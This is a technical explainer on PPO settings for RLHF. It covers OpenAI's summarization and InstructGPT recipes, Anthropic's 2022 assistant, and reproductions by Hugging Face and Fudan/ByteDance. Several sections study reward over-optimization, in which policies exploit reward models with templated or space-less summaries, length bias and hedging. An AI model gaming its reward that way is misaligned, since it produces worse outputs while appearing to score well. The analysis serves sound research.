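| KL coefficient (beta) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gamma | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lambda | library default | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The researchers chose the learning rates through a small amount of experimentation and rough extrapolation between model sizes, and decreased them linearly during training. If each epoch used one minibatch, as in Hugging Face's reproduction, training took about 7,800 gradient steps for the smaller model and 15,600 for the larger. PPO needs posts but no reference summaries, so the researchers could use 287,790 posts, including those whose summaries they had filtered out as too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable.

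Ziegler and colleagues did not state a value for lambda, but Stiennon and colleagues set it to 0.95. Swift, a current library for training language models, still uses 0.95 as its default for PPO. Its other defaults include a gamma of 1, a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a value network initialized from the reward model.

A lambda of 0.95 appears safe for summaries this short, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. For the first token of a 48-token summary, the observed outcome has a weight of 0.95⁴⁷, or 9 percent, and the average over all 48 tokens is 38 percent. The real reward therefore reaches every part of the summary directly, even while the value network is still poor. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the average weight would be 2 percent. Stiennon and colleagues did not report a comparison with other values of lambda, so their success shows that 0.95 was good enough for this task,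 but not that it was the best setting.

### How the KL coefficient sets the distance

The 2020 runs kept beta fixed instead of adjusting it toward a target, so the distance from the starting model was an outcome of training. Stiennon and colleagues list it for six policies:

| KL coefficient | Policy size | Reward model | Final KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.3B | first version | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 1.3B | third version | 3.8 |
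| 0.07 | 1.3B | third version | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.3B | third version | 19.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.3B | final version | 18.0 |
| 0.05 | 6.7B | final version | 14.0 |

The runs in the list differ in more than the KL coefficient, because the 0.35 run used an older reward model and an older starting policy. The three runs against the third reward model are a fair comparison, and among them, halving the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 made the KL five times as large. A steep rise is expected. If the starting model's scores were normally distributed, the KL of the optimal policy would grow with the inverse square of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient would quadruple the KL. This is only a rough guide, because these policies stopped well short of the optimum.

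The penalty was mild. At a KL divergence of 18 nats, it lowered the reward by an average of 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 points, slightly less than the one-point lead that gives a summary a 73 percent chance of being preferred.

The coefficient alone does not determine the final KL either. Hugging Face also used 0.05, and two of its runs with a 1-billion-parameter model ended at KLs of around 50 and 85.

### What the tuned models achieved

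Labelers preferred the 1.3B tuned model's summaries to the human-written references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate reference summaries. The 6.7B tuned model reached 70 percent, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Labelers gave 45 percent of its summaries a perfect overall score on a seven-point scale, compared with 23 percent of the references and 20 percent of the summaries from the supervised model it started from. It improved most in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information a summary contained.

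Longer summaries can cover more, and the tuned models had learned to write close to the length limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from the policies being compared and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives an estimate for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the 6.7B model's preference rate over the references fell from 70 to about 65 percent. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

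The reward model was more biased toward longer summaries than the labelers were. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers then judged the edits. When an edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time, while the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only about 65 percent of the time. When an edit lengthened the summary, both figures were close to 89 percent.

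The improvement carried over to news articles, which were not used in PPO training. On these articles, the 6.7B tuned model's summaries averaged 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the supervised Reddit model's and 5.54 for the reference summaries. The reference summaries were almost twice as long as the tuned model's.

These results don't show that human feedback is the best use of a labeling budget. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, so Stiennon and colleagues could not also collect a baseline in which labelers spent the same time writing good summaries for supervised training. Their reference summaries were not a very high standard, because they were written by Reddit users for their own posts.

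### Optimizing the reward model too hard

The researchers tested how far PPO could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained policies against the third version of the reward model with a range of KL coefficients and asked labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

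Samples from a policy at a KL of 250 nats show what kind of text the reward model scored highly. For a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continued with a complaint about effects on his progress, and ended with a plea for change. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent followed nearly the same template. They still conveyed roughly what each post was about, unlike the gibberish that appeared in 2019 with no KL penalty.

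Hugging Face's two runs at KLs of 50 and 85 failed in a similar way. The policy left out the spaces between words, and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred its summaries to the references less than 20 percent of the time. Yet these runs had a higher total reward than the others, even after subtracting the KL penalty. The optimizer had succeeded in maximizing reward, so a rising reward curve could not have revealed the problem.

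Collecting labels in batches was a partial remedy. For the final reward model, labelers judged thousands of new pairs from policies trained against the third reward model, including 4,256 pairs from the policy at 9.4 nats and 4,037 from the policy at 19. The final reward model was therefore trained on text from a policy about as far from the starting point as the final 1.3B policy. This probably helped keep its scores meaningful at that distance, although no experiment isolated the effect.

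### A comparison with best-of-N sampling

There is a much simpler way to use a reward model: draw N summaries from the supervised model and keep the one with the highest score. This needs no reinforcement learning, and the researchers calculated its distance from the supervised model with a formula:

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Choosing the best of 8 samples gives a KL of 1.2 nats, and the best of 512 gives 5.2. By the same formula, best-of-N would need well over 50 million samples per post to reach the 18 nats of the 1.3B PPO policy. Stiennon and colleagues report, without giving the data, that labelers found summaries from best-of-N and PPO policies similar in quality when the policies had the same average reward, but that PPO had moved further from the supervised model. If this holds, some of PPO's movement doesn't increase the reward, and the same KL doesn't mean the same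 degree of optimization for both methods.

The researchers also used best-of-N to compare ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, with their reward models without much compute. Selecting for ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than selecting with any of the reward models they tested.

In practice, best-of-N and PPO differ in when they use compute. Best-of-N must generate and score N summaries for every post. A PPO policy generates only one, but tuning the 6.7B model beforehand took about 320 GPU-days.

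## InstructGPT: the recipe at 175 billion parameters

OpenAI next used the summarization recipe to train GPT-3 to follow customers' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting InstructGPT models, which have 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The PPO stage differs from the earlier ones in three main ways: it uses each response only once, pairs the largest policy with a much smaller value network, and mixes ordinary web text into the updates.

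### Demonstrations and rankings

About 40 contractors supplied the human data. They first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers through supervised training. Customers mostly wanted open-ended work. In a labeled sample of their prompts, 46 percent asked for a piece of writing, 11 percent for brainstorming, and only 4 percent for a summary.

For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but these overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged the loss over them. This also took less compute, because the network had to process each response only once.

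PPO then needed only prompts, and it used about 31,000 from customers. Its starting policy was a supervised model trained on the demonstrations for two epochs, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. A frozen copy of this model served as the reference model. The supervised baseline in the results is a separate model that trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs.

### The PPO settings

| Setting | InstructGPT |
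|---|---|
| Rollouts in total | 256,000 |
| Rollouts per batch | 512 |
| Minibatches per batch | 8, with 64 rollouts each |
| Epochs per batch | 1 |
| Clip range (epsilon) | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient (beta) | 0.02 |
| Gamma | 1 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |
| Response length | up to about 1,000 tokens |
| Policy learning rate | constant after a 10-iteration warmup |
| Weight averaging | decay of 0.992 |

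Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. Weight averaging smooths out the noise of individual updates. At each step, the running average keeps 99.2 percent of its old value and takes 0.8 percent from the latest weights, so the influence of any one step halves after about 86 more steps.

The settings imply a short run of 500 iterations (256,000 rollouts in batches of 512) and 4,000 gradient steps (eight minibatches per iteration). Each prompt came up about eight times, with a new response each time. The next table compares this run with the earlier recipes, assuming the 2020 runs used one minibatch per epoch.

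| | 2019, TL;DR | 2020, 6.7B | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Passes over each rollout | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rollouts processed, counting repeats | 8 million | 4 million | 256,000 |
| Rollouts per gradient step | 512 | 256 | 64 |
| Gradient steps | 15,600 | 15,600 | 4,000 |

With a single epoch, clipping can only limit changes in the probability ratios caused by updates on other responses. It still has no effect in the first minibatch of each batch. By the eighth, seven updates have changed the network, so the ratios have moved even though PPO has not yet trained on the responses in that minibatch. In the 2019 and 2020 recipes, three of the four passes reused responses that PPO had already made more or less likely, so clipping also had to keep PPO from pushing their probabilities too far.

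Ouyang and colleagues tested batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 on the 1.3B model, and 512 did best in human evaluations. Minibatches of 32 were slightly better than 64, but 64 made better use of the GPUs. Training beyond 256,000 rollouts did not help. Ouyang and colleagues did not report a comparison of epoch counts, so the evidence for using one epoch comes from later work. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that several epochs per batch destabilized training, and its recipe also uses one. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback, settled on two epochs with the same batch size of 512.

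Without pretraining text in the updates, every run of the 1.3B and 6B InstructGPT models with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. The 1.3B summarization model had trained successfully at nearly twice that rate, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. One likely reason is that InstructGPT averaged each gradient over only 64 responses, which makes it noisier, though the tasks and the rest of the setup also differed.

Human ratings also depended on the KL penalty coefficient, beta. They were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. *AlpacaFarm* also chose 0.02 for human feedback but 0.002 for simulated feedback, so a good value for one reward model may not suit another.

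The published settings do not include lambda. This matters because responses could be about 20 times as long as the 2020 summaries, and at that length a lambda of 0.95 leaves the early tokens with almost no direct link to the final reward.

### One reward, many advantages

Ouyang and colleagues call the task a "bandit environment". In a bandit problem, the learner makes one choice, receives one payoff, and starts again. Here the policy receives a prompt, writes one response, and gets one score from the reward model, which ends the episode.

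InstructGPT's recipe gives each token its own advantage by combining a per-token KL penalty, a value function and generalized advantage estimation. The term "bandit" could suggest that the recipe treats the response as a single action with equal credit for all its tokens, but the term describes only how the task delivers its reward. In Hugging Face's reproduction of the summarization recipe, the trained value network acted much like a reward model for unfinished text.

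### A 6B value network for every policy

In the 2020 recipe, the policy, reward model and value network were all the same size. Ouyang and colleagues instead used one 6B reward model and a 6B value network for all their policies. As in 2020, the value network started from the reward model's weights. It was more than four times as large as the smallest policy and 1/29 the size of the largest.

InstructGPT used a 6B reward model instead of a 175B one for two reasons. A 175B reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value network. It would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. The 6B reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, led to equally strong policies. Using the same reward model and value network throughout also made the effect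 of policy size easier to see.

Using a 6B value network and a 6B reward model instead of 175B versions reduces the memory needed for the four networks from about 6.3 terabytes to about 3.3 terabytes, before counting averaged weights and intermediate results. Most of the remaining memory is for the policy. These estimates assume 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training, as in the estimate for the 2020 recipe, and 16-bit weights for a frozen one, so a 175B network needs 2.8 terabytes in training and 350 gigabytes when frozen.

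The 6B value network only has to predict the score that another 6B network will give to the 175B policy's answers. Its small size is therefore probably less of a handicap than it would be in mathematics, where predicting the reward means judging whether an unfinished solution will turn out to be correct. The published evidence is thin, since Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary experiments. Still, InstructGPT is an early example of a value network much smaller than its policy, an idea that researchers took up again for reasoning models in 2025 and 2026.

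### Mixing in pretraining text

PPO made the models better at customers' tasks but worse at some standard language tests. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but less aligned models. To reduce it, they added a second term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + c\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

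The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over the policy's responses. In the second, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, so it rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The coefficient $c$ was 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues write it as gamma, but it is not a discount factor. They named the combined method PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to models trained this way.

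Each gradient step added the PPO gradient from 64 responses to 27.8 times the next-token prediction gradient from 512 pretraining passages, or eight passages per response. The run used about 2 million passages in total. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), accurately describes this as a small fraction of GPT-3's original data, but the passages doubled the training time. With only four passages per response, the policy often got worse at predicting pretraining text as the run went on. Using 32 per response seemed to improve human ratings but took several times as long.

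The following table shows how well this worked for the 175B models. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension, DROP tests reasoning over facts and numbers in a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text. The translation test is from French to English. In the few-shot versions, the prompt includes solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
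|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
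| Translation, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Adding pretraining text in PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the few-shot losses on DROP and translation and all of the loss on SQuADv2, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. But on zero-shot DROP, it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost. Most of that loss already appears in the supervised baseline, so PPO was probably not its main cause.

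Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining data. On the 1.3B model, the researchers raised beta as far as 2, a hundred times the default, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. On the same model, a pretraining coefficient of 20 or more reversed the losses on both tests. A plausible reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the policy's responses to customers' prompts, where they can agree closely while still differing on a French sentence or a reading test. Pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text.

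The repair made the models less truthful than PPO alone did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 175B GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for PPO and 69 percent for PPO-ptx. At 1.3B, GPT-3 scored 19 percent, PPO 52 percent and PPO-ptx 29 percent, so the pretraining text removed most of the gain. The web text that preserves a model's general skills also contains the misconceptions.

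### What labelers preferred

In 85 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's responses to those of the 175B GPT-3. The figure was 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Labelers even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

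These comparisons include the effect of supervised training as well as PPO. The comparison with the 175B supervised baseline is a better measure of PPO's own contribution, and labelers preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time. Adding pretraining text made little difference to their preferences. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the models had not simply learned the original labelers' tastes.

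Some faults probably came from the reward. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, and then listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect the reward model learned to give hedging higher scores in general.

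Training the 175B model with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 4.9 for the supervised baseline and 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the models available to customers were trained on the same human feedback data as the published models, with a "similar but slightly different training method".

### Anthropic's assistant of the same year

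Anthropic published a PPO recipe a month after the InstructGPT paper. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters, also with a clip range of 0.2 and a gamma of 1. They trained the starting policy to behave as if it always had a prompt of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues, rather than training it on human-written demonstrations. They used one, two or four passes over each sample across experiments, and found that more passes usually made training more stable. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* later found the opposite, so the best number of passes probably depends on the rest of the setup. They also left out pretraining text, and their 52B model still improved on most standard tests, including HellaSwag, where InstructGPT's PPO stage without pretraining text had ended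 below GPT-3. The missing demonstration stage may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI's supervised baseline had already gotten worse on HellaSwag before any PPO.

Bai and colleagues used almost no KL penalty. Their coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and they thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, compared with up to 2 points at InstructGPT's coefficient. Ouyang and colleagues got poor results with no penalty. Anthropic's much larger reward model, with 52 billion parameters, may have made the penalty less important. To test how robust reward models were to optimization, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and ran PPO against one while using the other as a check. The two agreed up to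 about 150,000 training samples, after which the model that PPO was optimizing gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. Responses were also limited to 128 tokens, so drift had fewer tokens over which to accumulate.

Anthropic relied more on fresh data. For about five weeks, it gave its workers new policies roughly once a week, collected comparisons of their responses, and retrained both the reward model and the policy from scratch on the enlarged dataset. OpenAI's method allowed for such repetition, but most of its comparisons came from supervised models. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two 52B policies with the same settings and equally large datasets. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and the other had about 15,000 each from that model, best-of-N sampling and PPO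 policies. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The experiment shows that comparisons between better responses are more useful, but not that those responses have to come from PPO, because the mixture also included best-of-N responses.

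## What reproductions found: the details the papers left out

OpenAI's papers give the main settings of their PPO recipes, but many smaller choices appear only in the released code. Some of these choices determine whether PPO uses the correct token probabilities and rewards. Hugging Face reproduced OpenAI's 2019 style tasks and then its 2020 summarization recipe. Researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance instead tested common PPO tricks on a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

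### Two reproductions of OpenAI's code

In 2023, Hugging Face rewrote the 2019 code in PyTorch and compared it with the original, which used an old version of TensorFlow and ran only on machines with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs. Part of OpenAI's training text was missing or corrupt, so the researchers substituted similar datasets. On the two style tasks, the learning curves were nearly identical. This is good evidence that they had found every detail that matters for those tasks, because missing one would probably have made the curves differ. They did not try to reproduce the summarization tasks. A single run of the original code took almost four days and cost about $3,000, and its summaries looked overfitted even though the reward rose.

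Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction covered summarization and used the later recipe. It trained the open Pythia models in three sizes, with four random seeds each. OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately for supervised training, the reward model and PPO, but the reproduction used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all three. Larger models did better at every stage. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the best 6.9B model's summaries were preferred to the human-written references nearly 80 percent of the time. Both the 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. The judge also favored longer summaries, but the PPO models beat the supervised ones at every length.

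The reward models differed more than their accuracy on human labels suggests:

| Reward model | Agreement with human labelers | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The 1B reward model agreed with the judge less than half the time. This may help explain why the two runs that drifted to KLs of 50 and 85 nats, and that GPT-3.5 rated poorly, were both 1B runs. However, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a documentation page for its training library TRL, describes a more successful later 1B run that started from the same family of supervised and reward models. GPT-4o mini preferred its summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the supervised model.

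### Keeping token probabilities correct

The probability ratio and the KL penalty both compare log-probabilities of the same token, calculated at different times or by different networks. Anything that changes a log-probability without changing the policy therefore corrupts both.

Padding is one source of such errors. Prompts in a batch have different lengths, so the software fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. The network has to ignore these tokens, and the code has to number the other positions as if the padding were absent. For a one-token prompt followed by two padding tokens and a three-token response, the 2019 code numbers the six positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the response starts at position 1, just as it would without padding. If the code counted the padding, the response would start at position 3 and the network would give its tokens different probabilities.

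The padding token also has to differ from the marker that ends a text. Many programmers use one token for both, but Hugging Face advises against it. Supervised training ignores padding, so it would ignore the end marker too, and the model would never learn to stop.

Temperature is another source of errors. To make text less random, software can divide the network's raw outputs, or logits, by a temperature below 1 before converting them to probabilities. The training code must do the same when it calculates log-probabilities. Suppose the logits of two tokens differ by 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the policy samples the likelier token 81 percent of the time, but training code that skips the division would calculate 73 percent. PPO would then compute its gradient for a different policy from the one that generated the text. When Hugging Face left out the division in an informal test, the KL rose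 faster than expected and performance got worse.

Dropout distorts both the KL penalty and the probability ratio. The 2024 reproduction disabled it in all three stages of training, although this is strictly necessary only for PPO.

### Giving every response a usable reward

A reward model produces a number at every token, but its training uses only the number at the response's last token. The code therefore has to find that token after removing any padding. In the 2024 reproduction, it was the end marker.

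A policy can also write a response that never ends, which leaves no valid score. The 2019 style tasks gave a fixed score of −1 to continuations without a period in the right place. Hugging Face suspects that OpenAI did the same for summaries in 2020. The likely procedure was to sample 48 tokens every time, discard everything after the first end marker, and assign −1 if there was none. The fixed score keeps meaningless scores out of training and encourages the policy to finish within the limit, as the summaries from OpenAI's released model always do.

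If a Reddit post exceeded 512 tokens, the 2020 code removed its last paragraph instead of cutting the post off mid-sentence. In one example, this shortened the prompt from 519 to 449 tokens.

### Normalizing the reward model

A reward model has no natural zero because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a fixed score of −1 punishes a response only if ordinary responses score higher. The spread of the scores also matters, because PPO weighs them against the KL penalty.

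In 2019, OpenAI fixed both the zero and the spread. The code multiplies the network's raw output $s$ by a gain $g$ and adds a bias $b$, so the reward is $r = g s + b$. To find these two numbers, it first sets the gain to 1 and the bias to 0. It then samples responses from the original GPT-2 and measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. For a target mean of 0 and a target variance of 1, the solution is

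$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the raw scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5. A raw score of 3 becomes 0, and a raw score of 5 becomes 1. The code does this before training the reward model and again afterwards, since training changes the scores. Both times, it uses samples from the original GPT-2.

The 2020 recipe shifted the scores without rescaling them, by subtracting the reference summaries' average score from every score. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT in 2022, using the average score of their labelers' demonstrations instead.

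Subtracting a constant, the simpler method, preserves the meaning of a score difference, while rescaling changes it. In the example above, raw scores of 5 and 3 correspond to an 88 percent chance that a labeler prefers the first response. Multiplying them by 0.5 reduces the difference to one point, which would normally mean 73 percent. But subtracting a constant doesn't control the spread of the scores. In the 2024 reproduction, the standard deviation of the scores on validation data was 1.36 for the 2.8B reward model and 1.91 for the 6.9B one. Relative to that spread, the same KL coefficient of 0.05 was almost 30 percent weaker for the larger model.

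The choice of zero also changes what the fixed score for unfinished responses means. In 2019, −1 meant one standard deviation below GPT-2's average. When human-written summaries define zero, a model's own summaries can easily score less than −1. The 6.9B reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to two complete summaries from the 1B supervised model, so a fixed −1 would score an unfinished response above both. The reproduction's final PPO models still learned to end their summaries. TRL has an option that avoids the problem by subtracting a constant from an unfinished response's score instead of replacing the score.

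### Whitening rewards and advantages

Reward normalization happens before PPO starts, while whitening happens during PPO, separately for each minibatch. The 2019 code first whitens every token's reward, including its KL penalty, and then whitens the advantages that generalized advantage estimation computes from those rewards.

For both rewards and advantages, the code subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It then adds the mean back for rewards, so their average stays the same, but not for advantages, so their average becomes zero. For example, if two responses of four tokens each have scores of 1 and 2 and no KL penalties, the eight rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.696.

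| Original value | Number of tokens | Whitened, mean removed (as for advantages) | Whitened, mean kept (as for rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −0.54 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.71 |

Whitening the advantages subtracts their mean, which helps when the value network is wrong in the same direction everywhere. If it predicts 0 while all responses score about 4, every advantage is positive and PPO raises the probability of every sampled token. After whitening, PPO raises the probability of only the tokens whose advantages were above the minibatch average. GRPO later used a similar calculation within each group of responses to one prompt.

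Keeping the mean of the rewards can also penalize longer responses. In the example, tokens that originally had a reward of 0 now have −0.16, so each additional token lowers the total reward. Whitening divides each reward by the standard deviation $\sigma$ and adds a constant, $\mu(1 - 1/\sigma)$, where $\mu$ is the mean. The constant is negative when the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1, as is typical when a response of dozens of tokens receives a single positive score. In 2019 this could not favor short style continuations, because the code sampled exactly 24 tokens for each one, but it could favor short summaries, which vary in length.

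This may explain a result in the 2024 reproduction. When Hugging Face trained models with and without reward whitening, the models trained with it wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred those summaries less often. Among summaries of similar length, both did about equally well, so whitening seems to have changed the length of the summaries but not their quality.

Even the variance calculation can differ between implementations. TensorFlow divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, while PyTorch by default divides by one less. For nine evenly spaced rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, this gives variances of 0.0667 and 0.0750. The difference is negligible for thousands of tokens, but it can confuse anyone comparing two implementations on a small example.

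### Keeping the early updates small

Several details limit how much the networks change before the value network has learned anything useful. The 2019 value head started with weights of zero, so its first predictions were 0. The rewards were normalized to give GPT-2's responses an average score of 0, so these predictions were right on average.

The reward model's output layer, by contrast, started with random weights, whose standard deviation in the code is $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the width of the network. Stiennon and colleagues printed $1/(d+1)$ for the 2020 recipe, which Hugging Face calls a typo. The printed value matches the code if it is a variance, but anyone who reads it as a standard deviation gets much smaller weights.

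Value clipping limits how far the value network's predictions can move in each iteration. With a clip range of 0.2, a network that predicts 0 for a response scoring 4.5 needs roughly 23 iterations to close the gap, so the same clip range is stricter when rewards are larger. The learning rates of the reward model and the policy both decay to zero during training, so the last updates change little.

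### The Adam optimizer in TensorFlow and PyTorch

The most surprising difference Hugging Face found in 2023 was in the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second so that parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. It adds a small constant, epsilon, to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

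Both running averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them. PyTorch corrects the average of squares before adding epsilon, and TensorFlow adds epsilon to the uncorrected value. As a result, the same epsilon has a weaker effect in PyTorch early in training. After $t$ steps, PyTorch's epsilon is equivalent to a TensorFlow epsilon of

$$\epsilon\sqrt{1 - \beta_2^t}$$

where $\beta_2$ is the decay rate of the average of squares, usually 0.999. At the first step, the square root is 0.032, so PyTorch's epsilon is in effect 32 times smaller. Consider a parameter whose gradient is 10⁻⁵, with epsilon also at 10⁻⁵. In its first step, PyTorch moves the parameter by half the learning rate, and TensorFlow moves it by 3 percent of the learning rate. The two versions gradually converge, and after 2,000 steps the factor is 0.93.

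To measure the effect, the researchers saved the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's original code and trained on them with different optimizers. These were the results after the first two epochs:

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.0046 | 0.0202 | 0.0052 |
| Approximate KL between old and new policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
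| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, PPO clipped more than four times as many ratios, and the KL between the old and new policies was six times as large. The optimizer caused these increases, since changing only its formula brought both numbers back to nearly their original values (last column).

The effect on full training runs depended on model size. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version of Adam. GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, had much larger spikes in KL and reward with PyTorch's Adam, especially on the sentiment task. In one run, the KL from the reference model reached 17.5 nats, although the KL controller's target was 6. A learning rate copied from a TensorFlow recipe can therefore be too high in PyTorch.

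### PPO-max: testing the tricks separately

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* describes how researchers from Fudan and ByteDance trained a 7B Chinese chat model with ordinary PPO on 20,000 prompts that called for helpfulness and 8,000 harmful ones. The reward rose and the losses looked stable, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model overrated. Its responses grew longer, it drifted further from the reference model, and its perplexity fell, meaning it became more certain of each next token. The researchers recommend watching these three measures, because the problem did not show up in the reward or the loss.

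They then varied one part of the recipe at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide rewards by their running standard deviation | no clear effect |
| Normalize and clip rewards | steadier training, though probably only a delayed collapse with a tight clip |
| Normalize and clip advantages | similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| Add a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | stable over long training |
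| Add an entropy bonus | stable only with exact tuning |
| Vary the clip range of the probability ratio | little effect |
| Clip large gradients | hardly any visible difference |
| Start the value network from the supervised model instead of the reward model | similar final result |
| Train the value network before the policy | more stable training |
| Skip supervised training of the policy | severe loss of language ability |

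In these experiments, the KL penalty was essential for long runs, although Anthropic, which used a much larger reward model, had thought it might be unnecessary. The entropy bonus was more fragile, and changing its threshold by 10 percent was enough to make training fail. PPO's own clipping, which acts only within each iteration, did not prevent training from collapsing.

Starting the value network from the reward model, as OpenAI did in 2020 and 2022, showed little advantage over the other starting point tested. Training the value network for a while before the policy began to change did help, and the researchers recommend this in place of a learning-rate warmup. They advise against using every form of scaling and clipping at once, because adjustments to the advantages and the value loss interfered with each other.

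"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO" calls its preferred combination PPO-max. It normalizes and clips rewards using their running mean and variance, then adds a KL penalty. The value network starts as a copy of the reward model and is trained on its own before policy training begins. The recipe also clips gradients and the value loss, keeps only a small buffer of recent rollouts, and mixes in pretraining text as InstructGPT did. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps.

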